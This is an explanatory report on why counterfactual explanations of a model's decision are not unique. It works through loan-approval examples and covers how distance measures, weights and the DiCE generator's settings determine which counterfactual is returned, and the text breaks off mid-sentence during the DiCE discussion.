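# Why counterfactual explanations of a model's decision are not unique, and how the generator and its settings decide which one is returned

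## What a counterfactual explanation is and how one is computed

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different about their case for an automated decision to come out the other way. In the usual example, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the explanation is that the model would have approved the loan at £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed counterfactuals as explanations for people affected by such decisions. They intended these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again. None of these uses requires looking inside the model, which may combine millions of numbers in ways no layperson could follow.

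The question "what would have had to be different?" usually has more than one answer, though. A higher income, a smaller debt, or some of both might have secured the loan. The software that computes these explanations usually returns one altered case or a handful. Which ones it returns depends on how it measures distance, on numerical settings the user chose beforehand, and sometimes on chance.

### An applicant four points short

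A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". The facts it takes in about each case are called features. Most classifiers compute a numerical score from the features and compare it with a threshold. For example, a bank's classifier approves a loan if the score is at or above the threshold and refuses it otherwise.

A counterfactual is a version of the input to which the same model gives a different decision. Suppose a classifier uses only two features, income and debt. Each additional unit of income adds 2 points to the score, and each unit of debt repaid adds 1. An applicant who scores 4 points below the threshold could reach it by earning 2 more units of income or by repaying 4 units of debt. Each of these changes, with everything else in the application kept the same, produces a counterfactual.

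If *a* is the units of income added and *b* is the units of debt repaid, the score reaches the threshold where 2*a* + *b* = 4. That line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision switches. Here the boundary is straight, so anyone can read counterfactuals off it. The boundary of a neural network with twenty features is curved and can't be drawn, so finding a point on the other side takes a search algorithm, called a generator.

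### The search as a minimisation

Wachter and colleagues set the search up as follows. Among all possible altered inputs x′, find the one that gives the smallest value of

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, a list of the applicant's feature values, and x′ is a candidate counterfactual, a list of the same length. The model's score for the candidate is f(x′), and the desired score is y′. The squared difference between these scores is zero when they match and grows quickly as they move apart. The distance d(x, x′) measures how far the candidate is from the applicant's actual values. λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how much the squared difference counts relative to the distance.

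Computing a counterfactual is much like training a model, except that the optimiser adjusts the input data instead of the model's weights, which stay fixed. In the experience of Wachter and colleagues, any optimiser that could train the model could also find the counterfactuals.

The distance has to put features with different units on a common scale. Their suggestion was to add up the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

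d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs through the features. To get the MAD of income, take the median income in the data, note how far each person is from it, and take the median of those gaps. For five people with incomes of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 units, the median is 5, the gaps are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 7, and the MAD is 1. The one high earner makes no difference to it, whereas the standard deviation of the same five incomes is above 3. After the division, a change of one unit counts for little in a feature that varies widely between people and for a lot in one that hardly varies. Adding up plain differences, rather than their squares, also tends to leave most features exactly as they were, which helps when someone has to read the result.

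An experiment in the same paper shows how much the choice of distance matters. A small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, and the search looked for changes to these inputs that would make the prediction exactly average. One student had a grade-point average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a prediction slightly above average. When the distance used squared, unscaled differences, the search returned a grade-point average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. With the MAD-scaled distance, it kept the grade-point average at 3.1 and lowered the exam score to 34. For another student, the unscaled distance produced an impossible grade-point average of −1.6.

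### What λ does

Back to the loan. Let only income change, by *a* units, let income have a MAD of 1, and set the target y′ at the threshold. The candidate then misses the target by 4 − 2*a* points, and the quantity to minimise is

λ(4 − 2*a*)² + *a*

Its slope is zero where 4λ(4 − 2*a*) = 1, or 4 − 2*a* = 1/(4λ), so the solution falls 1/(4λ) points short of the target. At λ = 1, the shortfall is 0.25 points, with 1.875 units of added income. At λ = 10, it is 0.025 points. When λ is 1/16 or less, the best candidate is the unchanged original application.

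This happens because squaring a small miss makes the penalty very small. At λ = 1, closing the last quarter of a point would take another 0.125 units of income but reduce the penalty by only 0.0625. The minimum therefore lies just before the boundary, where the bank still refuses, so Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target.

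No finite λ fully closes the gap in this example, so whoever runs the search has to accept a small miss or place the target a little beyond the threshold. With a target 1 point beyond it, the result is on the right side as soon as λ reaches 1/4. The same issue appears in the paper's experiment on diabetes risk among women of Pima heritage, where the target risk score was 0.5 but the printed counterfactuals had a score of 0.51. For a woman whose original score was above 0.51, that result is still on the original side of a threshold at 0.5.

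A target too far beyond the threshold produces a larger change than the decision requires. With a target 10 points beyond the threshold and λ = 10, the solution raises the applicant's income by almost 7 units when 2 would be enough. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, raise this objection to the common practice of aiming for a probability of 1, since many models approve at 0.5 or above.

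The rest is routine if the boundary is straight, but with a curved boundary the search can also get stuck at a local minimum, a candidate that is better than those close to it but worse than one further away. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) ran the method in *RecourseBench* on up to 50 cases per dataset in which the model had given the unfavourable decision. On a linear model, it always found a counterfactual that flipped the decision. On a neural network with two hidden layers, it found one in 74% of cases for COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, and 70% for a dataset on credit default, so more than a quarter of the people tested in each would have received no usable explanation. These figures come from a reimplementation with one fixed choice of settings, and other settings might do better.

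The method is still used. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the 14 generators in its benchmark. For models that predict a quantity rather than a class, it did better than the only other generator tested and ran about nine times faster.

### What people ask of a counterfactual

Researchers judge counterfactuals by several criteria. *Validity* means that the model gives the altered input the other decision. *Proximity* is how close the counterfactual is to the original input under a stated distance. *Sparsity* is how few features change. *Plausibility* is how closely the counterfactual resembles inputs that occur in the data; a grade-point average of −1.6, for example, is implausible. *Actionability* means that the person concerned can make the change, so a counterfactual that requires someone to become younger is not actionable. *Recourse* means the steps by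 which a person can obtain the desired decision in future.

The objective above addresses validity and proximity directly, but sparsity only through the choice of distance. Furman and colleagues recount that researchers added plausibility and actionability as criteria because searches without them often led to unrealistic or impractical advice. The criteria also conflict. In their paper on the *counterfactuals* software package, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) point out that an input close to the original tends to get a similar score, so pursuing proximity makes validity harder to achieve.

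Researchers also measure plausibility in different ways. Ahmed and colleagues use the average distance from the counterfactual to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Furman and colleagues use the likelihood that a separate statistical model of the data assigns to the counterfactual. *PAR* (2026), which presents another generator, defines plausibility as high likelihood among the cases with the favourable outcome. A generator tuned to one of these measures may not do well on the others.

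### What a counterfactual does not claim

"With 2 more units of income, the model would have approved the loan" is a statement about the output of f for a certain list of numbers, so it holds regardless of how the world works. It is not a forecast of what will happen if the applicant takes a second job, because in practice changing one feature usually changes others.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives an example. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and the model approves when the salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. The applicant is $25,000 short, so the two obvious counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in this position save 30% of what they earn. A raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 to the balance, which counts as $15,000 in the model's sum, and together these close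 the gap. The salary counterfactual is correct about the model, but an applicant who followed it would seek a $25,000 raise when $10,000 would be enough.

Advice based on a counterfactual can also fail to produce the desired result. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farming team that moves a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual suggested a higher altitude. Higher ground is colder, so the predicted yield may not improve.

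Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as independent. They defended this choice by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson, and that someone who only wants to check their file for errors doesn't need one. This argument seems right for checking and contesting a decision, but it is much weaker for planning what to do next. Dandl and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals without causal knowledge are in general unsuitable for recourse, though they may indicate a direction.

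A counterfactual also differs from a ranking of features by importance. Methods such as LIME and SHAP assign each feature a weight for its contribution to a particular prediction. Suppose the loan model had a third feature, length of credit history, and a short history lowered our applicant's score by 3 points compared with an average one. The feature would rank high in importance. Yet with an average history the applicant would still be 1 point short, and the bank would still refuse. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) similarly argues that a feature can have a large weight in the prediction and no effect on the decision.

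Mothilal and colleagues add that LIME and similar methods describe a simplified approximation of the model, whereas a valid counterfactual gives the model's own output. This advantage is real but limited. The counterfactual about income is true of the loan model, but an applicant who receives only that one will not learn that repaying debt would also have worked.

### Three reasons why the answer can vary

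A fixed model can have many counterfactuals for one input, as the loan model does with income and debt. This non-uniqueness exists before anyone searches for a counterfactual.

Generators add further variation, because each returns only some of the possible counterfactuals. Which ones are returned can change with the generator, its settings (the numbers and options that its user fixes in advance, such as λ) and the seed, the number that starts a program's random draws. Wachter and colleagues started their search from several random points, kept the best result, and suggested that the other end points could serve as a set of alternatives. DiCE, the generator of Mothilal and colleagues, looks for such a set directly. Stefanowski (2026) writes in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that even very similar methods produce counterfactuals that differ significantly.

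The explanation can also vary if the model changes. Many tasks admit several models of about equal accuracy, which is called predictive multiplicity, and each may have a different decision boundary. This report covers non-uniqueness and the variation that generators add to it. A change of model matters mainly to someone who acts on an explanation and finds that the bank has since retrained its model.

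The term "Rashomon effect" is used for more than one of these. Leo Breiman took it from a Japanese film in which four accounts of one murder disagree, and applied it to the existence of many about equally good models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) and *ElliCE* (2026) use it in his sense. Dandl and colleagues use it for the many counterfactuals of one model, as do Artelt, Visser and Hammer in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022). Artelt and colleagues add that it is unclear which counterfactuals, or how many, a user should see, and that researchers who don't ignore the problem commonly formulate the search so that it has only one solution. The applicant who is 4 points short can still get a loan in two ways, even if the search returns only one of them.

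## Why one model admits many counterfactuals

The applicant who is 4 points short could get approved by raising income by 2 units or cutting debt by 4. Raising income by 1 unit and cutting debt by 2 would also work, as would raising income by 50, among many other options. The model approves all of these changes and does not rank them. When a model has more features and a curved decision boundary, the counterfactuals still fill a region on the other side of the boundary.

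Generators usually search this region for the counterfactual nearest to the original input, so the result depends on how distance is measured. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) treats recourse as finding the lowest-cost change that secures the desired decision, and notes that this definition does not specify the form of the cost. Most researchers use one of a few standard distances, often weighted to account for features on different scales.

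### One applicant, several distances

The simplest of these distances, L0, is the number of features that change. Changing only income or only debt gives a distance of 1, so the two tie, and changing both gives 2. The size of a change doesn't matter, so raising income by 50 units ties with raising it by 2 units.

The Manhattan distance, L1, adds up the sizes of the changes. Reaching the boundary takes 2 units of income alone or 4 units of debt alone, so the nearest counterfactual under L1 changes only income. The Euclidean distance, L2, is the length of the straight line from the applicant to the counterfactual. The shortest such line meets the boundary at a right angle, where income has changed by 1.6 units and debt by 0.8. These changes are in the same 2 to 1 ratio as the model's weights. When the boundary is straight, the nearest counterfactual under L2 always changes every feature that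 affects the score. L∞ is the size of the largest single change, which is smallest when income and debt each change by about 1.33 units.

The search for the nearest counterfactual can be pictured as a shape growing around the applicant until it touches the boundary. For L2 the shape is a circle, which can touch a straight line at any point on its curve. For L1 it is a diamond, which usually touches a line at a corner, where only one feature has changed. For L∞ it is a square, whose corners are the points where both features have changed by the same amount.

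Without weights, the choice of unit can change which counterfactual is closest. Suppose the bank records debt in units four times as large. Repaying the same debt now counts as 1 instead of 4, so under L1 changing debt is closer than changing income, although every applicant still gets the same decision. Dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), as Wachter and colleagues proposed, removes this problem because the MAD scales with the unit. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) calls the resulting distance scale free, though only "in some limited sense". The qualification is fair, since the closest counterfactual now depends on how much other people's data vary.

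### What the MAD does to the answer

Let feature *k* have weight wₖ in the score and a MAD of Mₖ, and let the applicant be *g* points short. A counterfactual on the boundary changes each feature by δₖ, so that Σ wₖδₖ = *g*. Its distance from the applicant is D = Σ |δₖ|/Mₖ.

One unit of distance allows a change of Mₖ in feature *k*, and that change is worth |wₖ|Mₖ points. Call the largest of these products P. Then

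*g* = Σ wₖδₖ ≤ Σ |wₖ|Mₖ · |δₖ|/Mₖ ≤ P · D

so D can't be smaller than *g*/P, and it equals *g*/P only if the whole change falls on features whose product is P. The nearest counterfactual therefore changes just one feature, the one with the largest weight times MAD. If two features share the largest product, they tie.

In the loan model the weights are 2 for income and 1 for debt. With an income MAD of 1, everything depends on the MAD of debt:

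| MAD of debt | Distance, income alone | Distance, debt alone | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 more units of income |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | a tie |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 units of debt repaid |

In the middle row, every mixture of income and debt changes also ties. For example, changing income by 1 unit and debt by 2 gives a distance of 2.

The three rows have the same model and applicant, and differ only in the spread of debts in the bank's data. A bank could tell the same applicant to earn more or to repay debt, depending on whether it computed the MADs from all its customers or only from this year's applicants. Scaling also changes the Euclidean answer, but gradually rather than in a jump. If debts vary four times as widely as incomes and the bank divides each change by the spread of that feature, the nearest point moves from 1.6 units of income and 0.8 of debt to 0.4 of income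 and 3.2 of debt.

The formula also fails for any feature on which more than half of people have the same value, such as a yes/no entry for past bankruptcy. The feature's MAD is 0, which would require dividing by 0, so whoever runs the search has to supply a scale by hand.

The one-feature rule holds when the boundary is straight and features can change without limit. Suppose the MAD of debt is 4, but the applicant owes only 3 units. Repaying all of it covers 3 points at a distance of 0.75, and half a unit of income covers the rest, for a total of 1.25. That is nearer than changing income alone by 2 units, so the nearest counterfactual changes both features. A generator that minimises L1 can therefore change more features than the decision requires. *GeCo* (2021) presents a generator that can mix several distances. With L1 alone, it changed on average 1.7, 2.9, 3.7 and 4.4 features in four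 experiments on artificial classifiers. When L0 and L1 each had half the weight, it changed only as many as it had to.

Wachter and colleagues tried three distances in their law-school experiment. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. To reach an average prediction, the student needed a grade-point average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6 under the unscaled distance, 2.9 and 34.1 when squared differences were scaled by the standard deviation, and 2.7 and 34.9 under the MAD-weighted distance. The student's problem was therefore mainly the grades under the first distance, the exam and very slightly the grades under the second, and only the exam under the third. Wachter and colleagues called the MAD-weighted distance "a sensible first choice" and expected people to refine it for each subject and task.

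### Boundaries that bend

With a straight boundary, exactly one counterfactual is nearest in Euclidean distance. The same is true if the approved region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs stays inside the region. If two counterfactuals were tied for nearest, the point halfway between them would also be a counterfactual and would be nearer than both, so a tie is impossible.

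A neural network's approved region need not be convex. In the extreme case, the refused inputs form a disc with the applicant at its centre, and every point on the rim is equally near. More realistically, the boundary comes close to the applicant in a few separate places. Suppose it lies 2 units of income away in one direction and 2.1 units of debt away in another, and both features have a MAD of 1. An exact search returns the income change. If debts in the data varied 10% more widely, the debt change would be at a distance of 1.91, and the search would return it instead. It would also return the debt change for an otherwise identical applicant who owed 0.2 units less. Two people with almost the same file could therefore receive advice about different features, and both would be given correct information about the model.

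A gradient-based search may miss the nearest point because each separate stretch of boundary can have its own local minimum. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* also describes the objective of Wachter and colleagues as hard to minimise reliably, comparing it to the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a long curved valley. The paper notes that the sparse solutions lie at kinks, where the gradient changes abruptly.

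### Trees, categories and exact ties

On a smooth boundary an exact tie is something of a coincidence. Tree models and categorical features make ties ordinary.

A decision tree sorts inputs by threshold questions, such as whether income is at least 30, and a tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) describes how the ensemble divides the input space into a finite number of boxes with sides parallel to the axes, with a constant prediction within each box. The nearest counterfactual lies in the nearest box with the desired class, and which box is nearest again depends on the distance measure.

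All points within a box get the same score, so the score can't be used to choose between them. Under L0, if only income has to change, every income inside the box is equally close. Different boxes can also be equally close, especially when features are whole numbers. If a model approves people with at most one open loan or at most two credit cards, someone with two loans and three cards could be approved with either one fewer loan or one fewer card. For categories such as "renting", "owning" and "living with parents", a common convention treats any two as equally far apart. If the model rejects a tenant but would approve the same person as an owner or living with parents, the two counterfactuals are at the same distance.

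*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a model with three yes/no features that outputs 1 when (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ is true. To apply this to loans, let 1 mean approval, x₁ that the applicant has a steady job, x₂ that someone guarantees the loan, and x₃ that the applicant owns a home. An applicant with a job but no guarantor or home is the input (1, 0, 0), which the model rejects. Removing the job gives (0, 0, 0), which it also rejects. Adding a guarantor gives (1, 1, 0) and adding a home gives (1, 0, 1). The model approves both, so this applicant has exactly two counterfactuals that change one feature.

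The counterfactual that adds a guarantor and the one that adds a house are equally far from the original input under unweighted L0, L1, L2 and L∞, because each changes a single yes/no feature by 1. Weighting the two features differently would break the tie, but somebody would have to decide whether a guarantor is easier to get than a house.

### Minimal change sets

We can also ignore distance and ask only which features would have to change. A set of features is a minimal change set if changing them can flip the decision but changing only some of them cannot. For the applicant with a job, the minimal change sets are {x₂} and {x₃}. Getting both a guarantor and a home would also flip the decision, but {x₂, x₃} isn't minimal because either change is enough on its own.

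Now take an applicant with no job, guarantor or home, the input (0, 0, 0). The minimal change sets are {x₃}, getting a home, and {x₁, x₂}, getting both a job and a guarantor. If distance is the number of changed features, getting a home gives the single nearest counterfactual. But getting a job and a guarantor may be the only change this applicant could make. So a unique nearest counterfactual doesn't mean there is only one way to change the decision.

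The number of minimal change sets can also be very large. Suppose a model approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, and an applicant meets none. Any 10 conditions form a minimal change set, so there are 184,756 of them, all the same size.

Minimal change sets have a counterpart for the original decision, called a sufficient reason. This is a minimal set of features whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. For the applicant with a job, it is {x₂, x₃}, because the model refuses anyone who has neither a guarantor nor a home, with or without a job. The applicant with none of the three has two sufficient reasons, {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}.

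Each sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of the minimal change sets, meaning that it shares at least one feature with every change set and would fail to do so if it lost any of its features. If a set of fixed features missed some change set, all the features in that change set would be free to vary, and varying them could flip the decision, so the fixed features wouldn't guarantee it. If the fixed features include at least one from every change set, no complete change set is free to vary, so the decision has to stay the same. The relation also holds the other way round, with the minimal change sets being the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. The complete list of one kind is therefore enough to work out the other, and Ignatiev and colleagues point out that programs for listing explanations rely on this.

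The duality also implies that there is only one minimal change set exactly when every sufficient reason consists of a single feature. If a sufficient reason for a refusal requires two or more features together, there are at least two minimal change sets that would reverse it.

### One closest world or several

Wachter and colleagues borrowed the idea of a closest counterfactual from philosophy, where people had already argued about whether several could be equally close. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed similar accounts of sentences such as "if I had struck the match, it would have lit". Roughly, that sentence is true if the match lights in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which I strike it. Stalnaker assumed that one world is always the most similar, while Lewis allowed ties.

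The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* illustrates the disagreement between Lewis and Stalnaker with an example that Lewis took from Quine. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, one could claim that Bizet would have been Italian or that Verdi would have been French. Lewis thought neither claim was true, because the two kinds of world are equally similar to the actual one. He accepted only that Bizet might have been Italian and that Verdi might have been French. Stalnaker replied that our notion of similarity is vague. Each way of making it precise makes one of the two claims true, but nothing settles which way is right.

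Stalnaker's defenders can also appeal to probabilities. Most people say there is a 50% chance that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, and a 50% chance that it would have landed tails. Since the two claims can't both be true, the chances add up to 100%, which suggests that one of the claims must be true. If both were false because heads-worlds and tails-worlds tied, people should answer 0% for each. The debate is still going on.

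The case of the applicant with a job is like that of Bizet and Verdi. On Lewis's view, we can say only that if the model had approved, the applicant would have had a guarantor or a home. On Stalnaker's view, there is one answer for each way of making similarity precise, and a set of weights is one such way. A generator that returns only the home fits Stalnaker's view, but a reader who doesn't know about the weights can't tell that the guarantor was as good an answer. On either view, "with a guarantor, the model would have approved" and "with a home, the model would have approved" are compatible because they start from different suppositions, and both are true.

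Ignatiev and colleagues follow the closest-world account strictly, treating every possible input as a world and measuring its distance by the number of changed features. A full explanation must then mention all the closest counterfactuals, so the explanation for this applicant is "x₂ or x₃".

Lewis and Stalnaker also disagreed about whether there has to be a closest world. Lewis asked how long a one-inch line would be if it were more than an inch long. Any such line could be slightly shorter and still be longer than an inch, so no world is the closest. The same problem arises when a bank approves only scores strictly above its threshold, because an applicant who clears it by any margin would also have cleared it by half that margin. Stalnaker's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* also discusses, is that differences too small for anyone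 to care about don't count, and that for the line the limit might be a millimetre. This seems right for loans, where nobody would distinguish incomes by fractions of a penny.

### Counting the ties in trained models

Ignatiev and colleagues tested how common ties are outside small examples, using models trained with XGBoost, a widely used program for building tree ensembles. They used 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features each and explained up to 200 predictions per dataset, 3,755 in all. For each prediction, their program had five minutes to list every counterfactual that changes the fewest possible features. It ran out of time on 428. The other 3,327 predictions each had between 1 and 17,697 equally close counterfactuals, with a mean of 117.8 and a median of 19. They attribute the long running times to long lists, so the unfinished cases would probably raise the mean and median.

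The thresholds in the trees cut each numerical feature into intervals, and the program counted each suitable interval separately, so these are not counts of different feature sets. Suppose the trees split income at 30, 40 and 50, the applicant earns 25, and any income from 30 upwards would change the decision. The program would count three equally close counterfactuals (30 to 40, 40 to 50, and above 50), although all three amount to "earn more". A distance that took the size of the change into account would keep only the first. In at least half of the predictions, changing a single feature was enough, and in those cases the number of different feature sets can't exceed the number of features, which was never above 60. Some datasets also had more than two classes, up to 11, and the program counted a change to any other class, so some of the counterfactuals may lead to an outcome that nobody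 wanted.

The same experiments also give a lower bound on the number of different minimal change sets. The program computed one sufficient reason for each prediction, and these had a median size of 8 features. Each sufficient reason is minimal, so for each of its features there must be a minimal change set that shares only that feature with it. Otherwise, one could drop the feature and the rest would still include a feature from every change set. A sufficient reason of size 8 therefore implies at least 8 different minimal change sets, so at least half of the XGBoost predictions had 8 or more. For small neural networks trained on the same datasets, the median size was 15. The change sets needn't be equally close, since some may require one feature to change and others several, and some may require changes that no person could make. Even so, such a prediction can hardly be said to have a single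 counterfactual explanation.

Ignatiev and colleagues think complete lists of closest counterfactuals take too much computation and are too hard to interpret. They instead propose explanations that cover a whole region of inputs.

### Properties that no method can combine

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) examines how far a better definition of "counterfactual explanation" could settle which one to return. It lists nine properties that one might want from an explanation method and works out which of them can hold together.

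Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend. On hot days it chooses the beach. It chooses the mountains on mild days if the friend likes climbing, and on freezing days if the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema. In their framework, an explanation is a set of feature values such as "hot" or "skiing".

*Success* means that every input gets at least one explanation, *non-triviality* means that no explanation is empty, and *equivalence* means that inputs with the same decision get the same explanations. *Feasibility* means that an explanation contains only values the input has, and *novelty* means that it contains only values the input lacks. *Coreness* restricts explanations to values shared by every input with that decision, such as hot weather if all beach days are hot. The remaining three concern whether the decision changes. *Weak validity* means that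 putting the explanation's values into this input changes the decision. *Strong validity* means that no input with those values gets the original decision. *Sceptical validity* means that the decision changes no matter what replaces the values named in the explanation.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of properties are impossible. Two of these results are unsurprising. Success, feasibility and weak validity can't all hold, because putting values into an input that already has them changes nothing. A non-empty explanation can't have both feasibility and novelty, because a value can't be both present in the input and absent from it.

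Success, non-triviality and coreness can't all hold together because the cases that receive a given decision may have no feature value in common. For example, the classifier chooses the cinema on both mild and freezing days, and for readers, climbers and skiers. Success, feasibility and sceptical validity can't all hold for a friend whose hobby is reading when the day is freezing. The classifier still chooses the cinema if the temperature changes to mild, if the hobby changes to climbing, or if the temperature changes to mild and the hobby to skiing. So replacing any particular set of present values doesn't always change the decision.

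Success, novelty and strong validity can't all hold for a lamp that lights when exactly one of its two switches is up. When both are down, the lamp is off, and flipping either switch turns it on. But "left switch up" doesn't guarantee light, because the lamp is off if the right switch is up too. The last two impossible combinations both include success, non-triviality and equivalence. These three can't all hold with feasibility when two inputs get the same decision but have no value in common. They can't all hold with novelty when the inputs that get a decision together contain every possible value, leaving no new one to suggest.

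Success belongs to all seven combinations. A method that never returned anything would satisfy the other eight properties, so in practice the choice is between weaker explanations for everyone and stronger ones for only some people. From the combinations that remain possible, Amgoud and Cooper derive five types of counterfactual explanation:

| Type | Claim | Example | Exists for every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
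| Global necessary | Every input without these values gets another decision | Beach: "hot" | No |
| Sceptical necessary | Replacing these values in this input, by anything, changes the decision | Mild day, climber, mountains: "mild" | No |
| Global sufficient | Every input with these values gets another decision | Cinema: "hot" | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, and this input has none of the values | Freezing day, reader, cinema: "hot" | No |
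| Credulous sufficient | Putting these new values into this input changes the decision | Freezing day, reader, cinema: "skiing" | Yes |

A "sufficient" reason in the hitting-set duality is enough to keep the decision, whereas the "sufficient" types in the table are enough to change it.

All the distance-based generators that Amgoud and Cooper reviewed return credulous sufficient explanations, the type with the weakest claim of the five. For the reader on a freezing day, "skiing" changes the decision only if everything else stays the same, because on a mild day a skier would end up at the cinema too.

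For this type they also prove that the methods satisfying success, novelty and weak validity are exactly those that rank all candidate explanations, place the ones that would change the decision above the ones that wouldn't, and return whichever rank highest. The theorem allows any order among the explanations that work, and each distance gives one such order. When the classifier has chosen the beach for a climber on a hot day, both "mild" and "freezing" would change the decision, and a distance that counts changed features ranks them equally. A distance that places mild nearer to hot than freezing leaves only "mild". All of these orders satisfy the three properties, so the properties give no reason to prefer one distance to another.

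Amgoud and Cooper suggest that the necessary types suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. They base this on general findings that people like short explanations, not on a test of the five types. The necessary types also couldn't replace the others, because they would give the reader on the freezing day no explanation.

Finding the nearest counterfactual can be hard even with an agreed distance. For models written as Boolean formulas, Amgoud and Cooper prove that the task is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Checking that a given counterfactual is the nearest is co-NP-complete, and so similarly hard. For a large model, a generator may therefore have to return the best counterfactual it finds in a limited search.

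## How DiCE produces a set of counterfactuals and what its settings do

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) is a generator that searches for several counterfactuals at once and aims to make them differ, so that a person who can't act on one suggestion might be able to act on another. Mothilal and colleagues presented it in 2020 as an extension of the search by Wachter and colleagues, and released it as an open-source package. The package has since gained other search methods, some of which work quite differently from the published one.

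### One loss for the whole set

The published method minimises a single quantity, called the loss, over k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together:

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term is the average penalty for missing the desired decision y. The second is the average distance from the original input x, multiplied by the proximity weight λ₁. The third, det(K), measures how much the counterfactuals differ from one another. It is multiplied by the diversity weight λ₂ and subtracted so that more diversity lowers the loss.

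For the penalty, Mothilal and colleagues chose a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the model favours the desired decision clearly enough. When the desired decision is approval, the penalty is

max(0, 1 − logit(f(c)))

The logit is the model's raw score before conversion into a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 1 to about 0.73. An application on the boundary therefore has a penalty of 1, a refused application has a penalty above 1, and an application with an approval probability of about 0.73 or higher has no penalty.

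For the applicant who is 4 points short, we can treat the points above the threshold as the logit. If the search is for one counterfactual that changes only income, by *a* units, and λ₁ is 0.5, the loss is max(0, 5 − 2*a*) + 0.5*a*. Up to *a* = 2.5, each extra unit of income lowers the hinge penalty by 2 and raises the distance term by only 0.5. The search therefore ends at 2.5 units, and the applicant is approved, whereas the squared penalty of Wachter and colleagues left the applicant slightly short. Two units would have been enough, but the margin in the hinge loss adds another half unit.

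DiCE's distance has one part for numerical features and another for categorical features. The numerical part is the average change, with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). The categorical part is the share of categorical features whose values differ from the original, and any two different values count as equally far apart.

### The determinant as a measure of diversity

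K is a k × k table of how similar the counterfactuals are to one another. The entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The determinant turns this table into a single number. Mothilal and colleagues took the idea from determinantal point processes, a family of probability models for selecting varied subsets.

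For two counterfactuals, K has 1s on its diagonal and the same similarity *s* in the two other places, so

det(K) = 1 · 1 − *s* · *s* = 1 − *s*²

Two identical counterfactuals have *s* = 1 and a determinant of 0. At a distance of 1, *s* is 0.5 and the determinant is 0.75. At a distance of 3, the determinant is about 0.94. The determinant never exceeds 1, so moving the counterfactuals further apart increases it by less and less.

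With three or more counterfactuals, the determinant is 0 whenever two of them are identical, however different the others are. The PyTorch version of DiCE has an alternative measure, 1 minus the average similarity, which lacks this property. For example, if two counterfactuals are identical and a third is at a distance of 1 from both, the alternative measure is 1/3, while the determinant is 0. A user who wants three different counterfactuals therefore has good reason to prefer the determinant.

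### Two income changes, or one income change and one debt change

Suppose the software has rescaled income and debt to run from 0 to 1. The model would approve the applicant if income rose by 0.20 or debt fell by 0.50, and all the counterfactuals below have a hinge loss of zero. Distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and λ₁ is 0.5. One pair raises income by 0.20 in one counterfactual and by 0.25 in the other. Another pair raises income by 0.20 in one and cuts debt by 0.50 in the other.

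| | Two income changes | One income change, one debt change |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the applicant | 0.225 | 0.35 |
| Distance between the counterfactuals | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Determinant | 0.093 | 0.654 |
| Loss at λ₂ = 0.05 | 0.108 | 0.142 |
| Loss at λ₂ = 1 | 0.020 | −0.479 |

The second pair's distance term is 0.5 × (0.35 − 0.225) = 0.0625 higher, and its determinant is 0.561 higher. It therefore has the lower loss when λ₂ is above 0.0625/0.561, or about 0.11. Below that value, the applicant hears only about income and doesn't learn that repaying debt would also work.

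The determinant increases with the distance between counterfactuals, so it favors changes to different features only indirectly. Two counterfactuals that both raise income can be far apart only if one of the increases is large. If one changes income and the other changes debt, the distance between them is the sum of the two changes, so neither change has to be as large for the same distance. The diversity term therefore tends to bring in a second feature.

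It also tends to make the changes larger than they need to be. Let S be the size of the income change plus the size of the debt change. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the loss of the mixed pair is

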